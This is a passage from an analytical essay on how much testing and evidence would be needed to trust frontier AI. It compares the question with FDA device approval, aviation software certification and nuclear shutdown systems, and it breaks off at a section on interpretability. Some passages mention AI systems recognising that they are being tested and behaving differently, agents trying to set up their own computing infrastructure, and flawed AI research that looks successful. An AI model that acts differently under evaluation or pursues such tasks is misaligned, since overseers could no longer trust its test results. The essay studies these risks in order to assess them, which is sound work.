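In 2020, the FDA deliberately deferred evidence. Hospitals feared running out of ventilators for COVID-19 patients, and the ordinary routes were too slow to help. In an emergency, the law lets the FDA authorise an unapproved product if it may be effective, its known and potential benefits outweigh its risks, and no adequate approved alternative is available. "May be effective" is a much weaker standard than the reasonable assurance that a PMA requires.

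The FDA published criteria for ventilators and for machines that companies could convert into ventilators, such as anaesthesia machines. Makers had to supply test results and show that their devices met recognised technical standards, but did not need a clinical trial. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory designed a simple ventilator within weeks, and the FDA authorised it soon after. If the review had taken 141 days, the average for a 510(k), the first wave of COVID-19 would have ended before the FDA decided.

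The engineers could omit the trial because doctors already understood what a ventilator has to do. A ventilator pushes a set volume of air at a set pressure, and engineers can measure both with an artificial lung on a bench. NASA's design had fewer parts than a standard ventilator, and its makers intended it to last for months, not years. The FDA put off asking for evidence about how the machines would hold up over the long term, how they would perform across many kinds of patient, and how consistently new factories could build them. It also waived some of its usual manufacturing rules.

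These gaps were less dangerous than the one for the hip. A ventilator that stops sets off an alarm within seconds, and a nurse can switch the patient to another machine or pump air by hand with a bag. Too much pressure can injure the lungs over days, but doctors monitor these patients constantly. The alternative was also much worse, because a patient who could not breathe might have had no ventilator, whereas someone with an arthritic hip could have had a well-tested implant instead of the ASR.

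An AI developer in a race could argue that it too faces an emergency and should act before it has all the evidence. The ventilator example supports that argument only where a failure would show quickly, affect only a few people and leave time to switch to something else.

Emergency work also slows ordinary reviews. The FDA moved staff to COVID-19 work, and the average total time for a De Novo decision rose from 213 days for requests received in 2019 to 369 for those from 2021. Other causes may have contributed, but the timing is consistent with the staff moves. After the emergency, the FDA told companies that wanted to keep selling their authorised ventilators to apply through the normal routes, with the evidence it had let them postpone.

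## How much testing would show that a catastrophic failure is rare enough?

A trial with 300 patients in each group can distinguish a 20% death rate from a 30% one. Aircraft makers have to support the claim that a catastrophic failure will happen less than once in a billion hours, so nearly every test of a good design will end without such a failure. A record with no failures still gives some evidence about the failure rate, and a short calculation shows how much.

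### What a clean record supports

Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for *n* hours without failing is e^(−λn). If a certain rate would give a clean record less than 5% of the time, testers who see a clean record can reject that rate with 95% confidence. Setting e^(−λn) equal to 0.05 gives λn ≈ 3, so the highest rate they can't reject is:

λ ≈ 3/*n*

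After 3,000 hours without a failure, for example, they can claim a rate of no more than about one failure per 1,000 hours.

Some systems act only when called on, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown. If such a system fails on each demand with probability *p*, it passes *n* independent demands in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05, 299 trials without a failure support, with 95% confidence, a failure probability below 1%.

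| Claim | Failure-free record for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| fails less than 1% of demands | 299 demands | 459 demands |
| fails less than 0.1% of demands | 2,995 demands | 4,603 demands |
| fails less than once in 10 million hours | 30 million hours | 46 million hours |
| fails less than once in a billion hours | 3 billion hours | 4.6 billion hours |

Three billion hours is about 342,000 years for one unit, or 34 years for 10,000 units running day and night. Boeing's 777-9 test fleet had flown about 4,700 hours by May 2026. Even if nothing had gone wrong, those hours would support only the claim that the failure rate is below about one in 1,600 hours. A flight-test programme is therefore far too short to show that an aircraft meets aviation's one-in-a-billion target.

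### Butler and Finelli's argument

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no practical amount of testing can establish such a rate for software. They considered a computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. It would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing. With 10,000 computers on test, the first failure would still take 114 years on average to appear, and these systems were so expensive that testers could rarely afford more than ten.

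Fixing bugs during testing doesn't shorten the wait enough. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers had removed one bug, and on 0.08% after they had removed six. Butler and Finelli extrapolated that the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but that finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Each successive bug causes failures less often, so testers have to wait longer to see it.

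They also rejected the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Suppose an aircraft follows the majority of three versions, each of which runs once a second and fails once in a million runs. The system fails when two versions fail together, which would happen about once in 100 million hours if the failures were independent, but could happen as often as once in 100 hours if they weren't.

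Programming mistakes come from human reasoning, and different people may make mistakes at the same difficult point. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs each. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

In more reliable software, no test of practical length can rule out this problem. If two versions fail together once in ten million hours, a hundred years of testing will probably reveal no joint failure. Testers who then assumed that the versions fail independently might calculate a system failure rate hundreds of times too low. The same caution applies to using one AI system to check another, particularly if developers trained both on similar data.

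Butler and Finelli saw only two options, requiring less reliability or giving up on measuring it. Aviation authorities had given up on measuring it, and rely on DO-178C instead. Nuclear operators have sometimes been able to require less. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe a reactor whose shutdown software had to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. That was enough because the reactor had other defences, including a simple backup system without software. The utility offered to run 5,000 simulated demands without a failure, slightly more than the number needed for 99% confidence. The tests were separate from the licensing process, which relied on qualitative arguments.

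### How little a clean record adds

A 99% confidence level doesn't mean that the system has a 99% chance of working. To calculate that chance, someone has to start with a belief about the failure rate and update it as evidence comes in, using Bayes's theorem. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini applied this method to software in 1993, with discouraging results. If observers know almost nothing about the failure rate at the start, and a system then runs for *t* hours without failing, they should put its chance of surviving another *s* hours at:

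*t* / (*t* + *s*)

When *s* equals *t*, the chance is one half. A system with one failure-free year behind it has only a 50% chance of a second, and observers who wanted a 99% chance of a failure-free next year would need 99 such years first. Littlewood and Wright's calculation for the reactor software gives a similar result. It starts by treating every failure probability as equally likely, so 4,602 failure-free demands give about a 50% chance of getting through the next 4,602 without a failure.

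Engineers who strongly believe a design is safe before a test will also give it better odds afterwards, but almost all their confidence comes from the earlier belief. Suppose their reasons to trust the design are worth as much as a billion failure-free hours. Another 1,000 failure-free hours would increase that total by only 0.0001%. The engineers therefore need good evidence for what they believed before the test.

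### After a failure and a repair

Regulators won't normally accept safety software with a known fault, so a failure during the test leads to a repair. The test results up to that point are then for an old version that nobody will use. Littlewood and Wright show that repeating the original test on the repaired version can be too lenient. A program that fails once in 1,000 demands has a 1% chance of passing 4,603 in a row. If its makers could keep repairing and retesting it, it would probably pass at least once in 100 attempts, even if none of the repairs improved it.

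Littlewood and Wright instead treat the failure as evidence about the repaired program too, since an early failure may point to careless work or an overly complex design. For the reactor software, their rule gives these lengths for the new test:

| Demand on which the first test failed | Further failure-free demands needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6,634 |
| 1,000 | 5,635 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 |
| 4,602 | 2,033 |

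The test required after a late failure is shorter than the original because the rule gives some credit for the earlier successes. That credit is reasonable if the repair affects only the faulty part of the program, but the rule makes no allowance for a repair that introduces a new fault. AI developers often correct a model by training it further, which can also change behaviour they didn't intend to change. They therefore have less reason to count the earlier successes, and after a failure they would probably need a new test at least as long as the original.

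### A million copies

A developer with enough computing power could run a million copies of an AI system at once. The copies would log three billion hours in 125 days, which fits within a twelve-month lead. Under Littlewood and Wright's approach, one failure and repair would raise the total to about 4.7 billion hours, which would take 198 days. Butler and Finelli's arithmetic therefore no longer rules out this much testing, at least for a developer that can pay for the computers.

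Some tests can also run faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that handles one input a month would need only 16 days of testing to meet their target if each test took a tenth of a second. But they warned that such slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and that someone still has to check whether each answer is right.

Checking a program's answers can take far longer than running the program. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes automated tests of a control program for Britain's defence ministry. The program alone could handle around a million cases per second on each processor core, but the rate fell to 320 when every answer was checked automatically. The check relied on a formal specification of the right answer, which nobody has for most of the open-ended work an AI system might do.

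Each of the million copies would also run for only 3,000 hours. As with GE's engine seal, adding copies can't reveal a fault that takes longer than that to appear. Testing an AI system that slowly builds up notes, plans or commitments requires long runs as well as many copies.

The 3/*n* rule also requires test situations to have the same distribution as situations in real use. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, insist that the match be exact. They give the example of software that stops doing its safety job when a particular combination of inputs switches on a hidden maintenance mode. If that combination never occurred in the old operating record but sometimes occurs in the new application, the software will fail there, however many hours it has run without failure. For the reactor, everyone agreed that the utility's simulator produced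 realistic demands. An AI developer would need a similar agreement about situations that may never have arisen before.

Testers must also recognise every failure. If they notice only half, a clean record of *n* hours supports an upper limit of about 6/*n* on the failure rate, instead of 3/*n*. If they can't recognise a certain kind of failure at all, they can't use the record to estimate its rate. A shutdown system that leaves a reactor running has obviously failed, but research done by an AI system might look successful for months despite a subtle flaw.

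Finally, the system's behaviour must stay the same between the test and real use. Ladkin and Littlewood require a constant probability of failure and software that in effect starts afresh each time, which rules out many AI agents that remember earlier work. They also describe a developer who assured assessors that some software didn't depend on GPS. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. An AI system might also detect that someone is testing it and behave differently, in which case three billion hours without a failure would be evidence only of its behaviour under test.

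### An action that can happen only once

A company can put an AI system in charge of developing its own successor for the first time only once. This step may not need to meet aviation's target, which suits fleets that fly for millions of hours. If the company would accept a 0.1% chance of disaster, 2,995 trials without a failure would support going ahead, and it could run that many in an afternoon if each were short. But it has no trials of the real action. Even if the action succeeds, that single success shows only, with 95% confidence, that the probability of failure was below 95%.

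The company could rehearse the action 2,995 times in a simulator. If no rehearsal failed, the result would support a failure probability below 0.1% in the simulator, but if the simulator's designers had left out how a rival or a power grid would respond, none of the rehearsals would test that response. The company could also count smaller actions of the same kind as tests, but it would then need to argue that the large action doesn't differ from them in any way that matters. DePuy's metal hip reached patients on the basis of a similar argument.

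### Recent proposals for AI

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) want regulators to certify AI systems against a published failure probability, as aviation authorities do. Regulators would also define the range of inputs each certificate covers, and developers would then test their systems by sampling.

The method starts with an input, such as a camera image of a pedestrian, and makes many small random changes to it. For each changed image, it records the confidence that the neural network assigns to its most likely wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, the curve gives the probability of a score high enough to cause an error, even if no error occurred in the sample. The method then averages the results over many images. It could in principle avoid the need for billions of tests, but only if the curve is accurate at its extreme end.

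The evidence so far comes from much more common errors. In one comparison using sentences with typos, the method estimated that a model was robust 94.44% of the time, and an exact count gave 94.61%. The estimate was good, but the gap of 0.17 percentage points is more than a million times larger than one in a billion.

Levy and Perl apply a one-in-a-billion target to an automatic braking system as a proof of concept, not a test of a real vehicle. They say that developers can calculate the sample size in advance with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. They don't give the number, but the standard form of the inequality, for values between 0 and 1, requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples to get within one in a billion of the true average at 99% confidence. At a million samples per second, that would take about 73,000 years.

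They acknowledge that the bell curve often doesn't fit language models when the input contains typing mistakes, that sampling may miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, and that the certificate doesn't cover unfamiliar inputs. The method therefore suits a camera subject to known kinds of interference much better than an AI agent with broad powers.

Other researchers extrapolate from the riskiest queries they have tested. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) does this by estimating how likely each query is to produce a harmful answer, instead of recording only whether it did so once. For example, if the highest probability is one in a million among 100 queries and one in 100,000 among 1,000 queries, then a developer would expect a one-in-10,000 query among the next 10,000 if the trend continued. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values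 in a sample, gives rules for extending such a trend. The forecast can cover far more queries than anyone could test, but it depends on past queries being representative of future ones.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports a test of a similar forecast. The researchers took 309 harmful requests, each worded 25 ways, and used 30% of the resulting 7,725 queries to reliably predict the worst risks among the other 70%. But they split a single set at random, so the two parts were alike, and the larger part was only a little over twice the size of the smaller. The test supports the statistical method, but it doesn't show that a forecast would hold for new kinds of request or for a deployment a million times larger than the test.

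Risk also depends on what happens after an AI agent fails. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four steps, such as an agent setting up its own computing infrastructure. Evaluators start the agent at each step ten times, and it fails all 40 attempts. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, these results show with 97.5% confidence that it could make at least 169 attempts in real use before its chance of completing the task exceeds 1%. If it keeps its progress, the same results support only 10 attempts, because it no longer has to complete all four steps in a row.

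Both figures assume that at every point in real use, whatever has happened before, the agent is no more likely to succeed at a step than it was in the evaluation. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption. The evaluation doesn't test it, and an agent that learns from its failures could violate it.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates where larger tests stop being useful, based on how much a clean result should shift someone's belief from a given harm rate towards half that rate. For a 1% rate, 138 harmless answers halve the odds that the rate is 1% rather than 0.5%, and 458 cut them to a tenth, so AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts, is large enough. For a 0.1% rate, 520 harmless answers reduce the odds by only 23%. Even 100,000 harmless answers can't halve the odds for harm rates below about one in 70,000.

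Kaur's alternative is a test that separates safe models from unsafe ones more sharply. Suppose a red team, a group that tries to make a system misbehave, succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the team fails against a new model, that result is as strong evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts at the 0.1% rate. Kaur chose these percentages for illustration. To measure them, a developer would need to try the red team on models already known to be safe or unsafe, and for rare catastrophic behaviour it would be hard to know that any model was safe.

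## What happened when these regulators met machine learning?

Aviation and medical regulators already have to rule on products built with machine learning, and their experience is the most direct test of whether the old methods work for these products. Engineers train a neural network, a formula with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called weights, instead of writing the product's rules by hand. They change the weights until the network's answers match a set of examples. The FDA has allowed more than a thousand AI-enabled devices onto the US market. Civil aviation had not certified any safety-critical AI systems by October 2025, according to AOPA, an American association of aircraft owners and pilots.

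### Which parts of DO-178C fail

Under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, developers trace each requirement down to the code that implements it. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, signed in July 2024, explains that training a model breaks this traceability. Engineers can write a requirement for the whole function, such as "detect other aircraft within three kilometres", but they can't derive from it what each weight should be. The trained weights take the place of the detailed requirements, and nobody can check them one by one against the requirement for the whole function.

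A single artificial neuron shows the problem on a small scale. It can compute the earlier rule for deploying an aircraft's spoilers, "(A and B) or C", where C means that the pilot has pulled a lever. Counting true as 1 and false as 0, the neuron works out

A + B + 2C

and deploys the spoilers if the total is at least 2. Now suppose that training produced a weight of 1.9 for C. If the pilot pulls the lever and A and B are both false, the total is 1.9 and the spoilers stay shut.

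Structural coverage would not expose this fault. The code contains only one comparison, so even MC/DC, the strictest measure, requires just one test in which the spoilers deploy and one in which they don't. A tester could use "A and B" for the first and A alone for the second, and both tests would pass without anyone trying the lever. For the handwritten version of the rule, MC/DC would have required a test in which the lever alone determined whether the spoilers deployed.

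An engineer can spot the 1.9 among three weights, but in a large network nobody can say which weight represents the lever. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer add that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. A single test can therefore produce 100% coverage, so the figure doesn't measure how thorough the testing was.

Much of the old system still works for machine learning. The program that multiplies and adds the weights on the aircraft's computer is ordinary software, and developers can apply DO-178C to it. The aircraft rules require that a system does its job and creates no unacceptable hazard, and the FAA expects them to be adequate for trained networks too. The missing evidence is evidence that the weights do what the aircraft needs.

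### What would replace the missing evidence

EASA, the European regulator, wants developers to fill this gap with "learning assurance", which means showing that they have found and corrected the errors in the training process and that the model also performs well on inputs it hasn't seen. As Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the guidance, developers have to:

1. define the conditions in which the model will operate;
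2. set quality requirements for the data, and check that the data meet them without critical gaps;
3. record how they produced each version of the model, from raw data to finished weights;
4. measure its performance on independent data, and put a numerical limit on how much worse it could do on new inputs;
5. test it with small disturbances and abnormal conditions;
6. show that it behaves on the aircraft's computer as it did on the computers used for training.

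Developers can then trace a fault to the data instead of to a line of code. If a traffic detector misses gliders, they can look up how many gliders were in the training set. But they may still not know which other aircraft it will miss.

The FAA has reservations about so much emphasis on process. In meetings with industry, its officials have asked for evidence about the finished model, including its expected error, how much its output changes when the input changes slightly, and whether the data cover every valid input. The disagreement resembles Rushby's conundrum about DO-178C, that evidence of careful work doesn't give a failure rate. Measuring the model's errors would give one, but only down to the level that is practical to test.

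For level C, the 3/*n* rule requires 300,000 hours without a failure. A hundred copies of the network running on realistic simulated flights could log those hours in 125 days. Level B would need a hundred times as many hours, and level A ten thousand times as many. So measured performance could support much of the case for a level C network, but very little of the case for a level A network.

At first, EASA will not accept any machine learning at levels A or B. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, attribute the limit to a lack of experience and of accepted methods. Going by the arithmetic, changing this would probably take a very large amount of experience, unless someone finds a method that doesn't depend on counting failures.

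In Aviation Week's *How To Demonstrate AI System's Safety*, Mark Roboff, then chairman of the SAE committee on AI in aviation, suggested a different model for the evidence, based on how pilots are examined. Examiners require suitable schooling and then watch the pilot fly, without inspecting the pilot's neurons. Certifiers could likewise judge a network by its training data and its performance in tests. The analogy is useful, and learning assurance follows it closely, but it has a limit. An examiner can pass a pilot after a short flight because people are broadly alike, and someone who lands well on a clear runway will still recognize one with snow on it. A short test gives much less reason to assume that a network will.

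### Frozen models and low-risk uses first

The FAA separates "learned" AI from "learning" AI. A learned system is frozen after training. The developer may collect data in service and train an improved version, but has to show that each new version is safe before installing it. A learning system keeps changing while it flies, so nobody can approve each version in advance. The developer would have to show that the learning process itself can't make the system unsafe, and the FAA thinks this may require new rules, such as repeated certification.

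The FAA gives learning systems lower priority. In 2024 it expected their assurance to stay at an early research stage for more than three years. For frozen systems in highly critical roles, it thought agreed methods "might be possible in three to five years" with focused research, or between 2027 and 2029. That estimate doesn't include the time a developer would then need to apply the methods to a product.

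The agency also wants companies to start with functions whose failure would have minor effects, or with small drones and experimental aircraft. Nobody yet knows which kinds of evidence are good enough, and regulators can find out more safely where a mistake would do little damage. Lighter requirements also make it affordable for companies to try. But regulators may not learn what they need to know about high-risk systems from success with low-risk ones. The FAA lists the step from advisory systems to safety-critical ones as a subject for further research.

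Collins Aerospace took this route with a function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. A small neural network replaces a conventional algorithm that needs much more computing. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its test results, and the two agreed in a formal "issue paper" on how the company could show compliance. Collins had deliberately chosen a level D function, since the pilot can ignore a poor recommendation. Level D also doesn't require structural coverage, the DO-178C objective that most obviously doesn't work for neural networks. The case shows that the FAA can accept a network under existing rules, but Collins didn't have to meet the hardest part of those rules.

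PilotEye, a more demanding case, uses cameras and a neural network developed by the Swiss company Daedalean to spot other aircraft. Its makers, Daedalean and the avionics company Avidyne, want approval at level C. Avidyne applied for certification in December 2021 (Future Transport News' *Artificial Intelligence for Flight Control and Situational Awareness*). By June 2025, regulators had completed two of four planned audits, and the makers expected approval by the end of that year (AIN's *Situational Intelligence Certifiable AI Empowering Pilots* (2025)). Almost four years after the application, AOPA reported that no such product had been certified.

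Developers might avoid some of these difficulties by pairing the network with a simpler backup that takes over when the network's output leaves a safe range. The FAA is also studying this approach, and asks why engineers wouldn't use the backup all the time if they can guarantee that it is safe. One reason is that the backup may be inefficient. For example, it may slow the aircraft down or turn it away. This approach works only if a safe and simple alternative exists.

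### A standard due in 2022

The joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, has spent more than seven years on a standard for machine learning. Its American and European halves are called G-34 and WG-114.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2019 | industry leaders launch the effort |
| April 2021 | SAE publishes a statement of concerns about existing standards |
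| autumn 2022 | original target for an accepted way to show compliance |
| December 2024 | the committee publishes a taxonomy of terms |
| April 2025 | first SAE ballot on the draft ends, with about 1,800 comments |
| June 2026 | target for the standard as of August 2025 |
| 31 December 2026 | current target |

Most of these dates come from *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE named after the draft. The last date comes from *WG-114*, the committee's page by EUROCAE. If the committee meets its latest target, the work will have taken seven and a half years, ten months longer than DO-178C took, and will finish more than four years late. The first issue will cover only frozen models that learned from labelled examples, and only up to level C. A study of how to extend it to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, is due in June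 2027.

Not all of this time is evidence of how long AI validation would take. Hundreds of people from different companies and authorities have to agree on the text, and a developer in a race wouldn't wait for them. But the committee also failed to agree on what evidence would be enough at levels A and B, and a developer who wanted to trust AI with something equally dangerous would face the same question.

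EASA is writing legal rules alongside the standard. In November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act, it proposed general requirements for AI that assists people or works with them. It planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply these requirements to particular parts of aviation (Bailey 2025, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*). Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026, but by September EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal (AVweb, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*).

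EASA (2026) also invited comments until August on exploratory technical guidance. The guidance covers reinforcement learning and, for the first time, "advanced automation", in which the human user may be absent.

### AI-enabled medical devices

Most of the AI-enabled devices on the FDA's public list help doctors read medical images. Nearly all reached the market through the 510(k) route, and a few through De Novo. The FDA has no separate deadlines for AI, so the general averages are a fair guide. In 2025, the average total time was 141 days for a 510(k) and 278 days for a De Novo request.

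These times are short partly because companies can gather much of the evidence from existing records. A company can test software that looks for bleeding in brain scans by running it on stored scans that doctors have already diagnosed. It doesn't need to wait for new patients or follow them for a year, as the maker of a heart pump does. But this method doesn't show what doctors will do with the software's output.

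The FDA has sometimes required more. One early De Novo device examines photographs of the eye and decides, without a doctor interpreting them, whether a patient with diabetes should see a specialist. Its maker first ran a trial in primary care clinics and compared the software's decisions with expert readings of more detailed images. Although the network did only one task and did not change with use, the company needed stronger evidence that its answers were right because no doctor would check each one.

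### Approving changes in advance

A frozen model becomes outdated as hospitals buy new scanners and treat different patients. If every significant update needed a new 510(k), a company that wanted to update its software every three months would still be waiting for clearance of the first update when the second was due. The FDA therefore allows a predetermined change control plan, which it reviews with the original device. In the plan, the company describes the changes it intends to make, how it will make and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

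Take an invented example. A company sells software that moves scans with suspected bleeding to the top of a radiologist's list. It works with scanners from two manufacturers, and the company wants to add a third. Its plan might allow this if the company:

- retrains the model with scans from the new machine;
- tests it on 1,000 scans that it has never used for training, 200 of which show bleeding;
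- finds that it detects at least 190 of the 200;
- confirms that it does no worse than before on the two older machines.

If the model detects only 185, the company has to keep selling the old version. The plan wouldn't let the company use the model to detect skull fractures or to report results without a radiologist, however well it does, because the FDA hasn't reviewed those uses.

The plan removes repeated review time, but the company still has to collect the scans and test each version. The plan also depends on foreseeing the change and agreeing on a test that would catch any harm from it. That is reasonable when the software does one thing, but the developer of a general-purpose AI system would have trouble setting a pass mark for everything that retraining might change.

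### What recalls show

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a 2025 study in JAMA Health Forum, gives some indication of how well this fast route works. The researchers matched the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices with its recall records. Makers had recalled only a small minority of the devices, but a large share of the recalls came within a year of authorization. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement. Recalls were concentrated among devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation, meaning no tests on patients or their data.

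The early recalls suggest that some faults were detectable before the devices went on sale, but they don't prove that a clinical study would have found them. Devices with and without clinical studies may differ in other ways. The recall study also found recalls concentrated among publicly traded companies, perhaps because their products have more users to notice a fault. A recall can also concern an ordinary software bug instead of the trained model, and it doesn't mean that anyone was hurt.

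For a similar reason, the low overall rate is only mildly reassuring. Many of the devices are recent, and a hospital may never notice that software misses slightly more tumours in one group of patients than in another. Such errors can be harder to spot than a worn hip implant, which eventually sends the patient back to a surgeon, because a missed diagnosis may be put down to bad luck.

### Nuclear power

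Nuclear regulators offer much less to compare. Engineers already use AI to help design reactor cores and plan maintenance, and researchers are working on reactors that could run with few or no operators. But Verma and Williams (2025), in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, found few concrete measures to govern these uses. The most significant guidance they knew of was a strategic plan from the NRC, which sorts AI uses by degree of automation and prepares the agency's staff to review applications. They also found that the few attempts to write safety cases for AI in industries like nuclear power were limited in scope, and the two they cite concern hypothetical systems. The nuclear record therefore offers little evidence of how long regulators would take to accept or refuse a learned safety system.

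### Why devices moved faster

Comparing the 141 days for a 510(k) with the nearly four years for PilotEye overstates how much longer aviation approval takes, because a device maker applies once it has its evidence, while an aviation company applies early and produces much of its evidence afterwards. PilotEye's makers also had to help regulators work out what to require, and a later applicant could reuse some of that work. Even so, the FDA has authorized hundreds of AI-enabled devices, while aviation regulators struggled to approve their first AI-enabled system.

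Severity is part of the explanation. Software that misses a bleed in a scan may harm one patient, while a collision-avoidance system that misses an aircraft may kill everyone on board both aircraft. EASA also limits machine learning by severity, excluding it from functions whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. But severity can't explain why Collins had to negotiate a special agreement for a system that only recommends an altitude.

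The form of the rules explains that case better. A company seeking a 510(k) mainly has to show that its device performs like an older one, and it can do this with test results even if nobody understands the weights. Aviation authorities normally also want evidence of how the software was built, and developers can't supply that in the usual form for a neural network. The authorities had to agree on a substitute first, even where little could go wrong.

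The FDA can also rely on a doctor to catch many of the software's mistakes. If the software and a radiologist each miss 5% of bleeds and their mistakes are independent, they will both miss only 0.25%. If the radiologist stops looking carefully at scans that the software has passed, that figure could rise towards 5%. EASA warned in a 2026 paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization that operators may trust AI too much or too little. A human check therefore justifies faster approval only if people keep checking, and do so before the harm occurs. A radiologist can still read a scan that the software ranked too low, but a reviewer can't do much about an irreversible action that an AI system has already taken.

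Nearly all of these systems are also narrow. The brain-scan software takes one kind of image and gives one kind of answer, so its maker can collect a test set that resembles real use. Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* expects manufacturers to continue with narrow applications that engineers can thoroughly verify. The first item on EASA's list, defining in advance the conditions in which the system will operate, would be hard for the developer of an AI agent that plans its own steps.

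## Which sources of evidence does AI lack?

EASA can ask developers to define a system's operating conditions in advance because engineers in older industries have usually been able to do so. Certifiers in those industries also tend to have a fixed design, a physical model that predicts its behavior, a record of failures in use, and a product that behaves in service as it did in testing. Each of these five things saves time by letting certifiers apply test results to cases they haven't tested. Frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) lacks all five to some degree, but some gaps are much worse than others.

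### A design that stays the same

An inspector who has seen one prototype pass its tests can approve a thousand aircraft built to the same drawings, but those test results don't cover a changed design. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore call configuration control, which ties each test result to a version, a minimal requirement for trusting any system.

In one way, a frozen AI model is more stable than an aircraft, because copies of its weights are identical and stay identical, while aircraft built from the same drawings differ slightly and wear. But the weights are only part of the system. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) treats a system's behaviour as the product of the model, its context and its scaffold, the surrounding software that gives the model tools and instructions. A company that freezes the weights and then adds a new tool or a longer memory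 has changed the design. It could freeze those too, but the system would be less useful.

The bigger difficulty is how quickly successors arrive. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from its release in March 2023. By June 2026, another 17 models had held the lead. Their median time in the lead was about seven weeks, and the longest was 98 days.

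The seven-week figure somewhat exaggerates the turnover, because Epoch AI counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error. The lead also passes between companies, so the median doesn't show how fast any one company replaces its own models. But Anthropic has replaced its Opus models at a similar rate. Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November 2025, and versions 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 followed in February, April and May 2026. Anthropic published its safety report on Opus 5 on 24 July. That's four replacements in 242 days, or about one every two months.

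At that rate, two successors would appear during the 141 days of an average 510(k) decision, and about thirty during the five years of evidence-gathering for the hypothetical heart pump. Any long study of a frontier model will therefore produce good evidence about a model that newer ones have already superseded.

Old evidence is still useful if the company keeps using the old model. Airlines fly the same types of aircraft for decades, and a developer likewise need not replace a validated model with its newest one. But the older model will be less capable. The top score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a company that froze a frontier model and spent a year validating it would finish 14 points behind the frontier. That is more than the gap of about 11 points between GPT-5, which scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-5.5 Pro,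 which scored about 161 the following April. Such a gap may be acceptable for running a power station, but much less so for a company competing to build the most capable model.

A developer can also carry evidence over from one model to the next, as the maker of a derivative aircraft does. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relies partly on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. It states that Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Fable 5 and shows no new worrying properties. Fable 5 had come out only 45 days earlier, so the comparison can't have taken long.

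The argument is sensible, but it has the same weakness as the one for DePuy's hip. With flight software, developers can use a change impact analysis to identify which old results still hold, but they can't do this for a neural network because further training can change weights throughout it. A new model may also be riskier than its close predecessors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the model's alignment risk as very low but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models, a difference Anthropic could find only by testing the new model.

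### A model that predicts behaviour outside the tests

With a validated physical model, engineers can use a few hundred tests to predict what will happen in thousands of conditions, including accidents that nobody would stage. Nuclear and aeronautical engineers rely heavily on such models, while medical device makers often have to run clinical trials instead. Flight software has no physical model, but engineers can read the code and work out what it will do with a given input.

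AI developers have some similar-looking formulas. Scaling laws relate a model's average error in predicting text to its size, training data and the computing power used to train it. They are often accurate, and a company can use them to plan a training run. The steady rise in Epoch AI's index is a similar but looser pattern. But both predict averages over many tasks. A developer could forecast that next year's best model will score 14 points higher and still not know whether it will delete a customer's database when a backup fails.

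The trends can also change slope, whereas the laws of heat flow stay the same when a company builds a new kind of reactor. The index rose by only 6 points a year for models without reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before it answers. Extrapolating from those models would have predicted less than half of the later progress.

One regularity concerns a specific property, a model's internal ability to recognise a test, rather than an average. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of four families of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, which found that this ability grows predictably with model size. A developer could use this to estimate how well its next model will recognise tests, but not to predict what the model will do once it has recognised one.

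Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, is the most promising substitute for a physical model. Three results from 2026 give an idea of what it can do:

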